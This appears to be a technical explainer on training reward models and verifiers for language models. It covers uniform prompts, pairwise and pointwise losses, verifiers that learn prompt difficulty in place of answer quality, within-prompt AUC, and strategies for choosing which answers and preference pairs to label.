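A prompt is uniform if its sampled answers all pass or all fail, and mixed otherwise. Whether a prompt is uniform depends partly on chance, so the same prompt can be uniform in one batch of samples and mixed in the next.

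### How often it happens

If the samples are independent and each passes with probability p, all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a uniform outcome is therefore

$$p^G + (1-p)^G .$$

| Pass rate | Chance of a uniform outcome, 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.168 | 0.028 |
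| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.430 | 0.185 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.663 | 0.440 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.923 | 0.851 |

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and putting a dataset's average pass rate into it greatly underestimates the share of uniform prompts. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems eight times each. The average pass rate was about 39%. If every problem had that pass rate, only 2% would be uniform. In fact, the model failed all eight times on 34.3% of the problems and passed all eight times on 17.1%, so just over half were uniform.

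Most of these problems have pass rates close to 0 or 1, where extra samples make little difference. While the model trained on the same problems, the share that were uniform (all pass or all fail) was 62% with four samples per problem, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Koyluoglu also fitted a beta distribution to the pass rates of a larger Qwen3 model. Under that fit, 18% of problems would still be uniform after 256 samples.

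*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that not knowing a prompt's pass rate has a similar effect. If the pass rate is known to be 0.5, eight samples almost never all pass or all fail. If every pass rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is still 0.5, but the chance that all eight pass or all eight fail is 2/9, or 22%.

### Counting the pairs

The number of pairs from a prompt, k(G − k), varies from one batch of samples to the next. To get the average, note that any two samples have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), and that there are G(G − 1)/2 ways to choose two samples. The expected number of pairs is

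$$G(G-1)\,p(1-p).$$

With 16 samples, that is 60 pairs at a pass rate of 0.5, about 22 at 0.9 and 2.4 at 0.99.

In the running example of 1,000 problems with 16 answers each, the number of pairs depends on how the outcomes of the 400 mixed problems are split. Suppose they fall into four groups, with equal numbers of problems on the easy and the hard side:

| Passes out of 16 | Problems | Pairs per problem | Pairs in all |
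|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 16 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 15 | 120 | 15 | 1,800 |
| 2 or 14 | 80 | 28 | 2,240 |
| 4 or 12 | 100 | 48 | 4,800 |
| 8 | 100 | 64 | 6,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 15,240 |

The team gets 15,240 pairs from its 400 usable problems, and the 100 evenly split problems supply 42% of them.

Counting pairs overstates the difference between an even split and a lone failure, because the 64 pairs from an even split reuse the same 16 answers. Many developers weight the pairs to allow for this. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, sampled six answers to each problem, removed the problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, and divided the loss on each remaining problem by its number of right-wrong pairs, which is k(6 − k) for a problem with k right answers. A problem with one failure then has the same weight as one with three, so the number of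 mixed problems matters more than the number of pairs.

When the loss needs pairs, it is common to remove prompts whose sampled answers all pass or all fail. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), for instance, uses four collections of questions with checkable answers and adds a pair for a question only if at least one answer is correct and another is incorrect.

### What cancels in a pair

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels. Training on pairs therefore does not directly optimize the accuracy of that part.

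Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what the loss does determine. If the better and the worse answer are drawn independently, the ideal score is the logarithm of how much more common an answer is among the better ones than among the worse ones, plus an arbitrary function c(x) of the prompt. For pairs of a passing and a failing answer, Bayes' rule turns this into

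$$r^*(x,y) = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{pass}\mid x,y) \;-\; \operatorname{logit} p(x) \;+\; c(x), \qquad \operatorname{logit} q = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Here P(pass | x, y) is the chance that the answer passes, as far as the model can tell from reading it, and p(x) is the prompt's pass rate. Cross-entropy on single answers targets only the first term. The first two terms sum to zero for an answer with a 90% chance of passing on a prompt where 90% of answers pass, and also for an answer with a 10% chance on a prompt where 10% pass. Both answers are average for their prompts, and the pairwise loss cannot rank one above the other.

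The same situation arises in conditional logistic regression, which compares members of matched groups, such as siblings. *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software* (Tennenbaum and Kapelner, 2026) traces the idea to a 1934 study of parental age and Down syndrome. The method takes the number of positive outcomes in a group as given and calculates the probability that these particular members had them. If 8 of 16 answers pass, there are 12,870 possible sets of passing answers. If one passes, there are 16. If all or none pass, there is only one possible set, and its probability is 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so the group has no effect on which parameters fit best.

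Standard statistical software discards such groups. *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates of the Binary Logit* (2020) reproduces output from Stata, which dropped three groups "because of all positive or all negative outcomes". *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) reports that discarding such groups removed 93% of the data from one analysis of military disputes between countries.

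### What labels on single answers add

With cross-entropy, every label contributes to the loss. If a reward model gives each of 16 passing answers to a prompt a score of 0.7, each one has a loss of 0.36, and training raises all 16 scores. This mostly teaches the network that answers to this kind of prompt tend to pass.

The variance of the labels shows how much of the data is of this kind. With z equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, it splits into two parts:

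$$\operatorname{Var}(z) = \mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,] + \operatorname{Var}(p).$$

The variance within prompts, E[p(1 − p)], arises when answers to the same prompt have different outcomes. The variance between prompts, Var(p), arises because some prompts are easier than others. Only the variance within prompts can help a reward model choose among answers to one prompt.

In the running example, 55% of the labels are passes, so their total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Using observed pass rates, the variance within prompts is 15,240/(256 × 1,000), or about 0.060. The other 0.188, or 76% of the total, is between prompts. Observed pass rates understate the variance within prompts by one sixteenth on average. With Koyluoglu's fitted pass rates, which are less extreme, 61% of the variance is still between prompts.

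A reward model could reduce its squared error on the training data from 0.2475 to 0.060 without reading the answers, by giving every answer the observed pass rate of its prompt. It would still be choosing at random among the 16 answers to each prompt. Removing the 600 uniform problems raises the share of the variance that lies within prompts from 24% to 60% and loses no pairs of a passing and a failing answer.

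Uniform prompts also affect what a model learns about the answers themselves. Suppose that some of the 16 passing solutions check their result and others don't. The labels are then evidence that checking made no difference on this prompt. *Estimating grouped data models* works out the effect for a linear regression that has a separate baseline for each group, where the slope for one clue f is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum \tilde f\,\tilde z}{\sum \tilde f^{\,2}},$$

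with the tilde meaning that the group's average has been subtracted. In a uniform group, every z̃ is zero. The group adds nothing to the numerator but still adds to the denominator, so it pulls the slope towards zero. In two datasets on countries, including the all-zero groups lowered the estimated effects by about 15% to 20%.

The effect would be larger in the running example. If checking varies as much on the uniform problems as on the mixed ones, including all 1,000 problems reduces its slope to 40% of what the mixed problems alone would give. This only compresses the scores when there is a single clue, but with several, it can change the ranking because the clues that vary mainly on uniform problems are weakened most. A neural network has no separate baseline for each prompt, so this is only a rough guide to how a reward model behaves.

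Single-answer labels have an advantage when few prompts have both passing and failing answers, because they allow comparisons across prompts. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation with 200 situations and eight actions in each. An action's true value depended on one feature, and nearly all the sampled actions within a situation had the same value of that feature. When an action had only a 2% chance of differing from the usual one, all eight had equal value in about 85% of the situations. Learning from individual rewards still led to better choices than learning from differences between rewards, because it allowed comparisons between actions from different situations. Adding a large enough random shift to all the rewards in each situation reversed the result, and varying difficulty has roughly that effect on pass rates.

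They also trained simple linear scorers on language-model answers to 800 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models as the targets. Learning from differences was clearly better once each prompt had 64 or more scored answers. With 512 answers per prompt, it cut the shortfall from the best available choice by 10% to 24%. Most reward-model datasets have far fewer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AceMath*, compared the two kinds of loss on actual reward models for mathematics, with six answers to each problem. Their 72-billion-parameter model reached a best-of-8 accuracy of 69.5% with the Bradley-Terry loss and 68.7% with cross-entropy. They had already removed the uniform problems from the data, so the comparison favours the pairwise loss on mixed prompts but doesn't show whether adding the uniform problems back would have helped or hurt cross-entropy.

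### How much a uniform result proves

A prompt with no passes in 16 samples need not be impossible. The highest pass rate that is still compatible with G failures in a row, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − p)^G = 0.05:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/G}.$$

Sixteen failures in a row are compatible with a pass rate as high as 17%, and eight with one as high as 31%. Similarly, 16 passes in a row are compatible with a pass rate as low as 83%. For larger samples, the upper bound after all failures is close to 3/G, where G is the number of samples, so it shrinks slowly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) assembled 190 MATH problems on which a small Qwen model's 512 attempts either all passed or all failed. For an all-fail problem in that set, the bound is still 0.6%.

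The bound is a worst case, and the actual number of uniform prompts with intermediate pass rates depends on the dataset. Under Koyluoglu's fitted distribution, about a fifth of the problems that are uniform after 16 samples would become mixed with 16 more. In the running example, that would be nearly 120 of the 600, most with only one or two exceptions among the 32 answers. The estimate is less reliable for the hardest problems because the fit used only eight answers per problem, too few to distinguish a pass rate of one in a thousand from zero, and because a beta distribution assumes that no problem has a pass rate of exactly zero.

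When all 16 samples fail, the result doesn't show whether the problem is hard or its reference answer is wrong. A sound problem with a pass rate of 5% fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, while a problem with a wrong reference answer may fail every time, however good the generator is.

### The limits of "no signal"

Whether a prompt's outcomes are all the same depends on what is labelled. If 16 solutions to a prompt all pass on their final answers, about three would contain a wrong step at the rate ProcessBench found for MATH. Labelling the reasoning instead would make the outcomes mixed and give 3 × 13 = 39 pairs. The true number is probably lower, since flawed reasoning is rarer on easy problems, but it is unlikely to be zero.

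*SCOPE-RL* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where a group of attempts with identical rewards gives no reward-driven update. When all the attempts pass or all fail, a pass-or-fail reward is constant, but another reward may still vary within the group. Koyluoglu simulated a reward that averages ten criteria, and with eight attempts per problem, almost no groups had identical rewards. The resulting differences are useful for training only if the criteria track something the developer cares about.

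Label errors can also make a uniform prompt look mixed. Suppose every answer to a problem is correct, but the answer check wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers. With 16 samples, there is a 15% chance of at least one rejection. Usually there is exactly one, in which case the problem passes the filter and contributes 15 mislabeled pairs.

Answers with the same label can differ enough to be worth ranking. Liu and colleagues scored answers with an existing reward model, then chose passing examples from the highest-scoring passes and failing examples from the lowest-scoring failures, partly to avoid correct answers that the check had rejected. This raised the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter reward model slightly, from 67.1% to 67.4%, but did not add pairs from problems whose answers all passed or all failed. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) leaves out pairs of nearly equal quality because the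 loss would still push their scores apart.

Finally, a uniform prompt is good evidence about difficulty. Knowing the difficulty doesn't help pick the best of 16 answers, but it helps a developer judge whether the best one is good enough to show to a user. Best-of-16 returns an answer even when all 16 fail. A reward model trained on single answers can give all 16 low scores, but one trained only on pairs can give them high scores because its scores include the arbitrary term c(x).

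Tennenbaum and Kapelner show that discarded groups can improve the comparison within the remaining ones. They first estimate the effects of background variables from pairs with the same outcome, then use those estimates as a starting point for analysing the pairs with different outcomes. In simulations, this made real treatment effects easier to detect, especially in small samples. The method assumes that background variables have the same effect between pairs as within them, which may not hold for reward models. Answers to hard problems tend to be long, so length may predict failure across a dataset even if the longer answers to any one problem are usually better.

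## Learning how hard the prompt is instead of how good the answer is

A reward model trained on single answers can lower its loss by predicting how hard the prompt is. This shortcut makes the scores look accurate, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt.

### A scorer that never reads the answer

Take a dataset in which a third of the prompts always pass, a third always fail, and the rest pass half the time. Suppose a scorer sees only the prompt and returns its pass rate. If it has to give a verdict, it is right on every answer to the first two thirds of the prompts and on half of the answers to the rest:

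$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac56 \approx 83\%.$$

Its AUC is even more flattering when the tester pools the answers to all prompts. Two thirds of the passing answers come from prompts that always pass, and two thirds of the failing answers come from prompts that always fail. The scorer ranks a passing answer above a failing one unless both come from prompts that pass half the time. This happens for one pair in nine and produces a tie, which counts as half:

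$$\tfrac89 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac19 = \tfrac{17}{18} \approx 0.94.$$

The scorer is also perfectly calibrated. But it gives every answer to a prompt the same score, so best-of-16 picks at random and is right 50% of the time, which is the generator's average.

A second scorer has the opposite strengths. It judges answers perfectly on prompts whose answers pass half the time, and gives a score of 0.5 to every answer to the other prompts.

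| | Sees only the prompt | Reads the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 83% | 67% |
| Pooled AUC | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Best-of-16 accuracy | 50% | 67% |

The second scorer looks worse on the first two measures, yet no reward model could do better at selection.

Training can favour the shortcut because difficulty is often easier to learn than correctness. A reward model can read a prompt's topic and length directly, but it may have to redo the work to find an error. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) used the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, a few counts of characters and symbols, and which model was answering to predict whether two small models would solve MATH problems. The predictions had an AUC of 0.83 on held-out problems, though there were only 17. In the invented dataset, learning only how hard each prompt is cuts the cross-entropy loss from 0.69 to 0.23.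 In the running example of 1,000 problems, differences between prompts account for 76% of the variance in the labels.

### Heimdall

The most direct test of whether uniform prompts teach this shortcut comes from ByteDance. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a generative verifier for competition mathematics. They collected problems from competition websites, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B write 16 solutions to each, and labelled each solution by checking its answer. They gave the verifier only the final write-up of each solution, without the long reasoning before it. The verifier reasoned about the solution, then output 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the verdict matched the label and −1 otherwise.

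Before training, they removed every problem whose 16 solutions all passed or all failed. They expected such problems to teach the verifier to give high scores on easy problems and low scores on hard ones, instead of checking each solution for mistakes.

The model's accuracy in judging solutions to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training. It passed OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 80.9%, in fewer than 20 training steps. Taking a majority vote over many verdicts on each solution raised accuracy to about 97.5%. A second training run that kept the uniform problems did worse, and the gap widened as training went on.

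This is a single comparison, which Shi and Jin show as a curve without giving a final figure for the second run. They also used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the verifier to keep. That probably didn't inflate the main result much, since the verifier reached 96.0% with voting on the held-out AIME 2025, but they give no AIME 2025 result for the unfiltered run. On the other hand, a verifier can raise its plain count of correct verdicts by recognising difficulty, so the test should have favoured the run that kept the uniform problems, if it favoured either.

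Other results confirm that the filtered verifier's verdicts depend on the answers. On AIME 2025, the generator solved 54.2% of problems in a single attempt. Shi and Jin drew 256 solutions to each problem and 64 verdicts on each solution. They averaged the verdicts for each final answer and subtracted a penalty for answers that few solutions reached. This raised accuracy to 83.3%, compared with 70% for majority voting and a ceiling of 93.3%. Four problems had only one correct solution among the 256, and the verifier found one of the four. Difficulty alone also didn't explain the verifier's errors, since it misjudged 17 of 64 solutions to a problem that the generator solved 67% of the time.

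Removing uniform prompts weakens the shortcut but does not eliminate it. If 15 of a problem's 16 answers pass, a verifier that approves all 16 is still right on 15 of them. In the running example, a scorer given only each problem's observed pass rate would give the right verdict on 91% of the answers, with a pooled AUC of 0.98. After the team removes the 600 uniform problems, the same scorer would still be right on 77%, with an AUC of 0.86.

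### When most of the labels are failures

Shi and Jin also tried their verifier on ten Olympiad proofs, and human experts agreed with nine of its verdicts. But eight of the proofs were flawed, so a verifier that rejected every proof would have been right eight times.

The same arithmetic can ruin a verifier during training. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to critique a mathematics solution and end with "True" or "False". They first fine-tuned the models on critiques written by a small language model that could see the reference solution, keeping only the critiques that reached the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning, and when about 75% of the solutions were wrong, the verifier quickly learned to label nearly every solution false. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this.

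A verifier that always answers "False" is right 75% of the time on such data. One that reads the solutions and judges 70% of the correct ones and 70% of the incorrect ones accurately earns less reward, so training favours always answering "False". With an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions, that strategy is right only 50% of the time, and training favours reading the solutions. A verifier that has collapsed into always answering "False" also has difficulty recovering, because their method samples 16 critiques of each solution and compares the rewards. If all 16 end in "False", the rewards are identical and the solution produces no update.

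Imbalance harmed ranking less in SWE-RM, where even eight failures for every pass mainly shifted the scores. Scores can fall for every answer without changing their order, but a verifier that gives every answer the same verdict can no longer rank them.

Having equal numbers of passing and failing answers across the whole dataset doesn't prevent a reward model from learning how hard the prompt is instead of how good the answer is. The invented dataset has this balance, and a scorer that uses only the prompt still classifies 83% of the answers correctly.

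### Balancing the verdicts on each prompt

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, balance the data within each prompt. They train one model as both generator and verifier, without reference answers:

1. The model samples 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer stands in for the correct one.
2. The model judges up to eight solutions with that answer. The problem stays in the training data only if it approves most of them.
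3. It gives the same number of verdicts on a solution with the least common answer, where the target verdict is "wrong".

Their case for equal numbers is partly mathematical. Let p₊ be the probability that the verifier approves a solution with the common answer, and p₋ the probability that it approves the one with the rare answer. The training method subtracts the average reward within each set of verdicts and divides by the standard deviation. In terms of log-odds, the expected update then points in the direction

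$$\sqrt{p_+(1-p_+)}\;\nabla \operatorname{logit} p_+ \;-\; \sqrt{p_-(1-p_-)}\;\nabla \operatorname{logit} p_- ,$$

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. (Pan and colleagues use log probabilities instead, an approximation that is exact only when both probabilities are 0.5.) If the two square roots are equal, the update widens the gap between the two log-odds. As with the Bradley-Terry loss, any part that depends only on the prompt cancels, so the verifier gains nothing by learning how hard the prompt is.

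They also argue that the square roots steer training towards whatever the verifier does badly. If it approves right solutions 95% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time, the weights are 0.22 and 0.50, so the wrong solutions have more influence. This works only while the verifier is unsure. If it approves wrong solutions 99% of the time, their weight drops to 0.10, even though these are its worst mistakes. Balance is therefore probably better at preventing a collapse than reversing one.

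For comparison, the CoVerRL paper combined majority-vote labels with an existing method that has no such balance. The verifier, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, came to reject almost every solution, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. CoVerRL avoided both problems, but it also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the balance may not be the only reason.

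Balance may also have a drawback. A verifier that is always trained on as many right solutions as wrong ones gets little evidence that most answers to very hard problems are wrong. CoVerRL raised the verification accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 58.8%, but the trained model solved only 14.6% of these problems at the first attempt, so rejecting every solution would have been right about 85% of the time.

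### When difficulty is worth knowing

Best-of-N only compares scores for answers to the same prompt, but a developer who sets a threshold holds scores from different prompts to the same cutoff. Yang and colleagues built a system that declines to answer if the chosen answer's average score is below 0.20. They gave it 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and averaged the points on a scale from −100 to 100. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, majority voting scored 11.4 over five benchmarks, and their verifier raised this to 32.7. On AIME 2024, the score rose from −60.0 to −13.3.

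Under the same scoring, both abilities are equally valuable in the invented dataset. Answering every prompt at random scores 0 on average. The scorer that sees only the prompt raises this to 33 by declining the prompts that always fail. The scorer that reads the answers also reaches 33, by picking a right answer whenever there is one, although it still answers the prompts that always fail. A reward model that did both would score 67. Training it only on prompts that pass half the time would give it no examples of prompts it should decline, which is a good reason to keep some uniform prompts, at least for setting the level of the scores.

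A score can be useful even when it mostly reflects how hard the question is. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe on the internal activations of reasoning models to predict whether their answers to factual questions were right. The probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. But its AUC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was only about 0.64 to 0.65, and selecting answers with it worked about as well as majority voting.

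They therefore used the probe to teach Qwen3-14B to state better confidence levels. On unfamiliar question sets, the calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113. When they removed the differences between answers by labeling every answer to a question with the average of the probe's scores for that question, the error fell slightly further, to 0.099.

Developers can also use difficulty to decide where to spend computing power. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are as it writes in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. Early in an answer, this certainty mostly reflected how hard the question was, and it reflected whether the answer was right mainly near the end. They used the early signal to decide how many answers to sample and the late signal to weight the votes. Accuracy rose from 78.71% to 79.54%, with 82.4% fewer generated tokens than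 when sampling a fixed number of answers. A developer who needs to estimate both difficulty and correctness can therefore use a separate score for each.

The objection is weaker for reinforcement learning. Adding the same amount to the reward of every attempt at a prompt leaves the expected update unchanged, and methods that subtract the prompt's average reward cancel the added amount completely. An error in the reward model's estimate of difficulty therefore doesn't change the expected update to the generator, provided it shifts all the scores for a prompt equally.

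This affects how to read the most striking result in favour of calibration, which comes from two early reward models of Shum and colleagues. The models were almost equally good at selection, but model A had better AUC and calibration, and training collapsed only with model B. Both learned from 20,000 trajectories, but model A's data had two passes per failure and came from several generators and task collections. Model B's data had four failures per pass and came from one task collection, with attempts by a generator other than the one under test.

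The collapse more likely came from poor ordering of attempts within tasks than from poor calibration across prompts. Training compared 16 attempts at each task and subtracted their average score, so an equal shift in all the scores for a task would have cancelled. In 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen tasks, A usually scored successful attempts high and failed ones low, while B gave many successful attempts low scores and many failed ones high scores. Best-of-32 can miss this because it depends only on the top-scoring attempt.

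A third reward model, with poor calibration and only 5,000 training trajectories, was similarly harmful. After reinforcement learning with it, the coding agent solved 12.0% of SWE-bench Live tasks, compared with 20.4% when SWE-RM supplied the reward. On Terminal Bench, the figures were 15.0% and 31.3%. SWE-RM had about 20 times as much training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration either.

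SWE-RM is also evidence that a reward model can be well calibrated without training on every kind of uniform prompt. Shum and colleagues removed tasks with no successful attempts because they suspected unfair tests or vague instructions. The model still had a calibration error of about 0.05 on attempts by both Qwen3-Coder generators.

### Testing for the shortcut

Pooled AUC is a poor test because almost all of its comparisons are between different prompts. Bulut splits it into two parts:

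$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}},$$

where λ is the share of pairs of a passing and a failing answer that come from the same prompt. The running example has 8,800 × 7,200, or about 63 million, such pairs, of which only 15,240 are within a prompt. So λ is 0.00024. If the second term stayed the same, going from random to perfect ranking within prompts would raise the pooled AUC by about 0.0001. In practice, a model that reads answers better will also improve on the second term, but pooled AUC can't show which ability produced the improvement.

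Pooled and within-problem AUC can differ widely. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut found that estimating problem difficulty without looking at the solutions gave a pooled AUC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts success from a model's activations after the first four tokens. The probe's AUC was 0.849 when pooled but 0.496 within problems, no better than guessing.

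*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out that pooled scores can even rank two methods in the wrong order, and compares the effect to Simpson's paradox. Calibration can mislead in the same way. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of getting a confidence score from nine models and used the scores to weight votes. The best-calibrated method had a calibration error of 0.005, but it ranked a right answer above a wrong one to the same question only 52.2% of the time and needed only 10% fewer samples than ordinary voting. The method that ranked best within questions, at 62.3%, had a calibration error of 0.030 and needed 46% fewer samples.

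*SWE-RM*'s comparison of finished reward models shows a similar pattern. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of tasks without a reward model, an earlier reward model from the DeepSWE project had a pooled AUC of 0.740, close to SWE-RM's 0.768. Best-of-32 accuracy was 66.2% with the DeepSWE model and 74.6% with SWE-RM. The DeepSWE model's scores may mostly reflect how easy each task is, or they may separate correct from incorrect attempts fairly well but be much too high for a few failures. Computing AUC within each task would help distinguish these explanations.

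To compute a within-prompt AUC, a tester takes each prompt that has both passing and failing answers, finds how often a passing answer outscores a failing one, and averages over prompts. A scorer that sees only the prompt gets exactly 0.5. Zhou and colleagues weight each question equally, while Taubenfeld and colleagues weight each pair equally. With 16 answers per prompt, weighting by pair makes a prompt where half the answers fail count more than four times as much as a prompt where only one fails. For probes, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) also subtracts each problem's average activation and puts all attempts at a problem in either the training data or the test data.

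Another test is to train a second model on the prompts alone and measure how much the reward model improves on its predictions. The pass rate of the other attempts at a prompt is a convenient substitute for the second model, but it ranks every failing attempt above every passing attempt at the same prompt. If 8 of 16 attempts pass, a passing attempt has 7 passes among the other 15, and a failing one has 8.

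A model that can tell right from wrong answers to the same prompt may still be using a shortcut other than prompt difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question, using a probe that reads the language model's internal activations before the answer is stated. The probe picked the right answer in 71% of 237 pairs. Its accuracy was 76% on pairs in which the wrong answer committed to a conclusion first, but only 52% on the rest. A simple model based on word frequencies beat the probe, with 76% accuracy over all the pairs.

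## Which answers to label and which pairs to keep

Even when a prompt has both passing and failing answers, developers have to choose which answers to label and which pairs to train on. A person may have time to read only two or three of a prompt's 16 answers. Some developers pick answers that the current reward model misjudges, some keep pairs with a wide gap in quality, and some keep pairs with a narrow gap. All of them report better results than random selection, partly because they define a "hard" example differently.

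### Convincing wrong answers

The best-known procedure produced PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset that Lightman and colleagues published in 2023. They used active learning, in which the current model helps to decide what people label next. In a short first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, people judged several alternative continuations at each step, many of them repetitive. The second phase had ten rounds:

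1. The generator writes many solutions to each problem.
2. An answer check removes the solutions with the right final answer.
3. The current process reward model ranks the rest, and the highest-scoring ones go to people for labelling.
4. The researchers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far.

Lightman and colleagues select "convincing wrong-answer" solutions for labelling, which are solutions that reach a wrong final answer but get a high score from the reward model. The wrong answer means at least one step is wrong, and the high score means the reward model missed it. Labelling such a solution therefore corrects a known mistake, while labelling a wrong solution with a low score mostly confirms what the reward model has already learned.

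This selection skewed the data toward wrong answers. In the first phase, 85.1% of solutions ended in the right answer, compared with 13.2% in the second. The second-phase step labels were less skewed, with 74.1% of steps correct, because a convincing solution can have several correct steps before its first mistake.

Some of the 13.2% were correct solutions that the researchers added on purpose, and others were correct solutions that the answer check had wrongly rejected. Ranking by score concentrates these wrong rejections near the top. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 solutions to a problem are right and the check rejects 1% of them. Five of the 505 rejected solutions are misgraded, but a good reward model will score those five highly. If all five reach the top 20, they make up a quarter of what people are asked to read. In PRM800K, people could correct the error, but an automatic pipeline that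 kept the answer check's label would train on it.

To test the idea, the researchers again used small models, with their large reward model as the labeller. They trained a selector on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. In each training set, 80% of the solutions were the most convincing wrong ones, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. They estimated from the slopes of fitted lines that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions.

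The largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend. The paper's best explanation is that taking 200 out of 1,000 leaves less room for choice. The method saves only on labeling, since it needs many extra samples and an answer key.

They then tried retraining the selector as labels came in. The process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better than those from the fixed selector. The 2.6-fold estimate comes from a selector trained once, so it isn't evidence that retraining between the ten human rounds helped.

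### The case for easy pairs

For preference pairs, "easy" usually means that one answer is much better than the other. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for such pairs from the Bradley-Terry model. Let p be the probability that a labeller prefers the better answer. If every pair had many votes, the loss would weight the two possible orders by p and 1 − p. Most datasets have one vote per pair, so the weights are 1 and 0. When the reward model's scores differ by d, the squared difference between the two losses is

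$$(1-p)^2\,d^2 .$$

Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately. Since the average of (1 − p)² is Var(p) + (1 − E[p])², they conclude that the loss is most accurate when p is high and varies little from pair to pair. Collecting more votes instead would be expensive, since by their calculation it takes 97 votes on an evenly balanced pair to estimate p to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

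The derivation does not fully support the conclusion, because d² grows as the answers move apart. If the reward model's scores are right, the product is zero for two equally good answers, rises to a peak at a gap of about 1.3, then falls. Label noise gives a simpler argument for the same advice. A single vote is wrong with probability 1 − p, so by the earlier formula for random errors it is worth (2p − 1)² of a clean label. When p is 0.55, that is only 0.01.

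They trained a reward model on pairs from HH-RLHF, used it to measure the gap in every pair, and kept the pairs with the widest gaps. As a check, GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each. In the fifth with the widest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half of the pairs, and it matched the original label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the narrowest gaps, close votes were common and GPT-4 matched the original label less than 50% of the time.

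Reward models trained on the wide-gap pairs were about as accurate on held-out pairs as those trained on random subsets of the same size, but they had higher "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the preferred answer. This measure can rise even when the model ranks answers no better. If a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and its scores for the two answers in each pair differ by 1, its calibrated accuracy is 0.59. Doubling all the scores raises that to 0.65 without changing any rankings.

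Reinforcement learning gives better evidence. When a Llama-2 generator with 7 billion parameters was trained using a reward model that had learned from the widest 60% of pairs, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's chosen ones 89.8% of the time. The figure was 80.1% with all the pairs and 80.5% with the best random subset. The other two generators also did best with selected pairs, at 40% and 50% of the data. When Lin and colleagues kept the narrowest pairs instead, the reward models' accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

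HH-RLHF has noisy labels, so these results don't show whether narrow pairs are bad in themselves. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate difficulty by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treated as true quality, so that a pair couldn't look hard merely because a flawed model scored it wrongly. Easier pairs still gave consistently better results for reward models and generators, especially with small base models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset. Easier pairs kept their advantage when the reward estimates were noisy.

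Some evidence weighs against cutting that far. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports training generators on pairs filtered by reward difference. Two different filters performed almost equally well when the closest 20% or 40% of pairs were dropped, but performance fell sharply when 90% were dropped. The paper suggests that some harder pairs are useful, though the drop could also come from having so much less data.

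### The case for hard pairs

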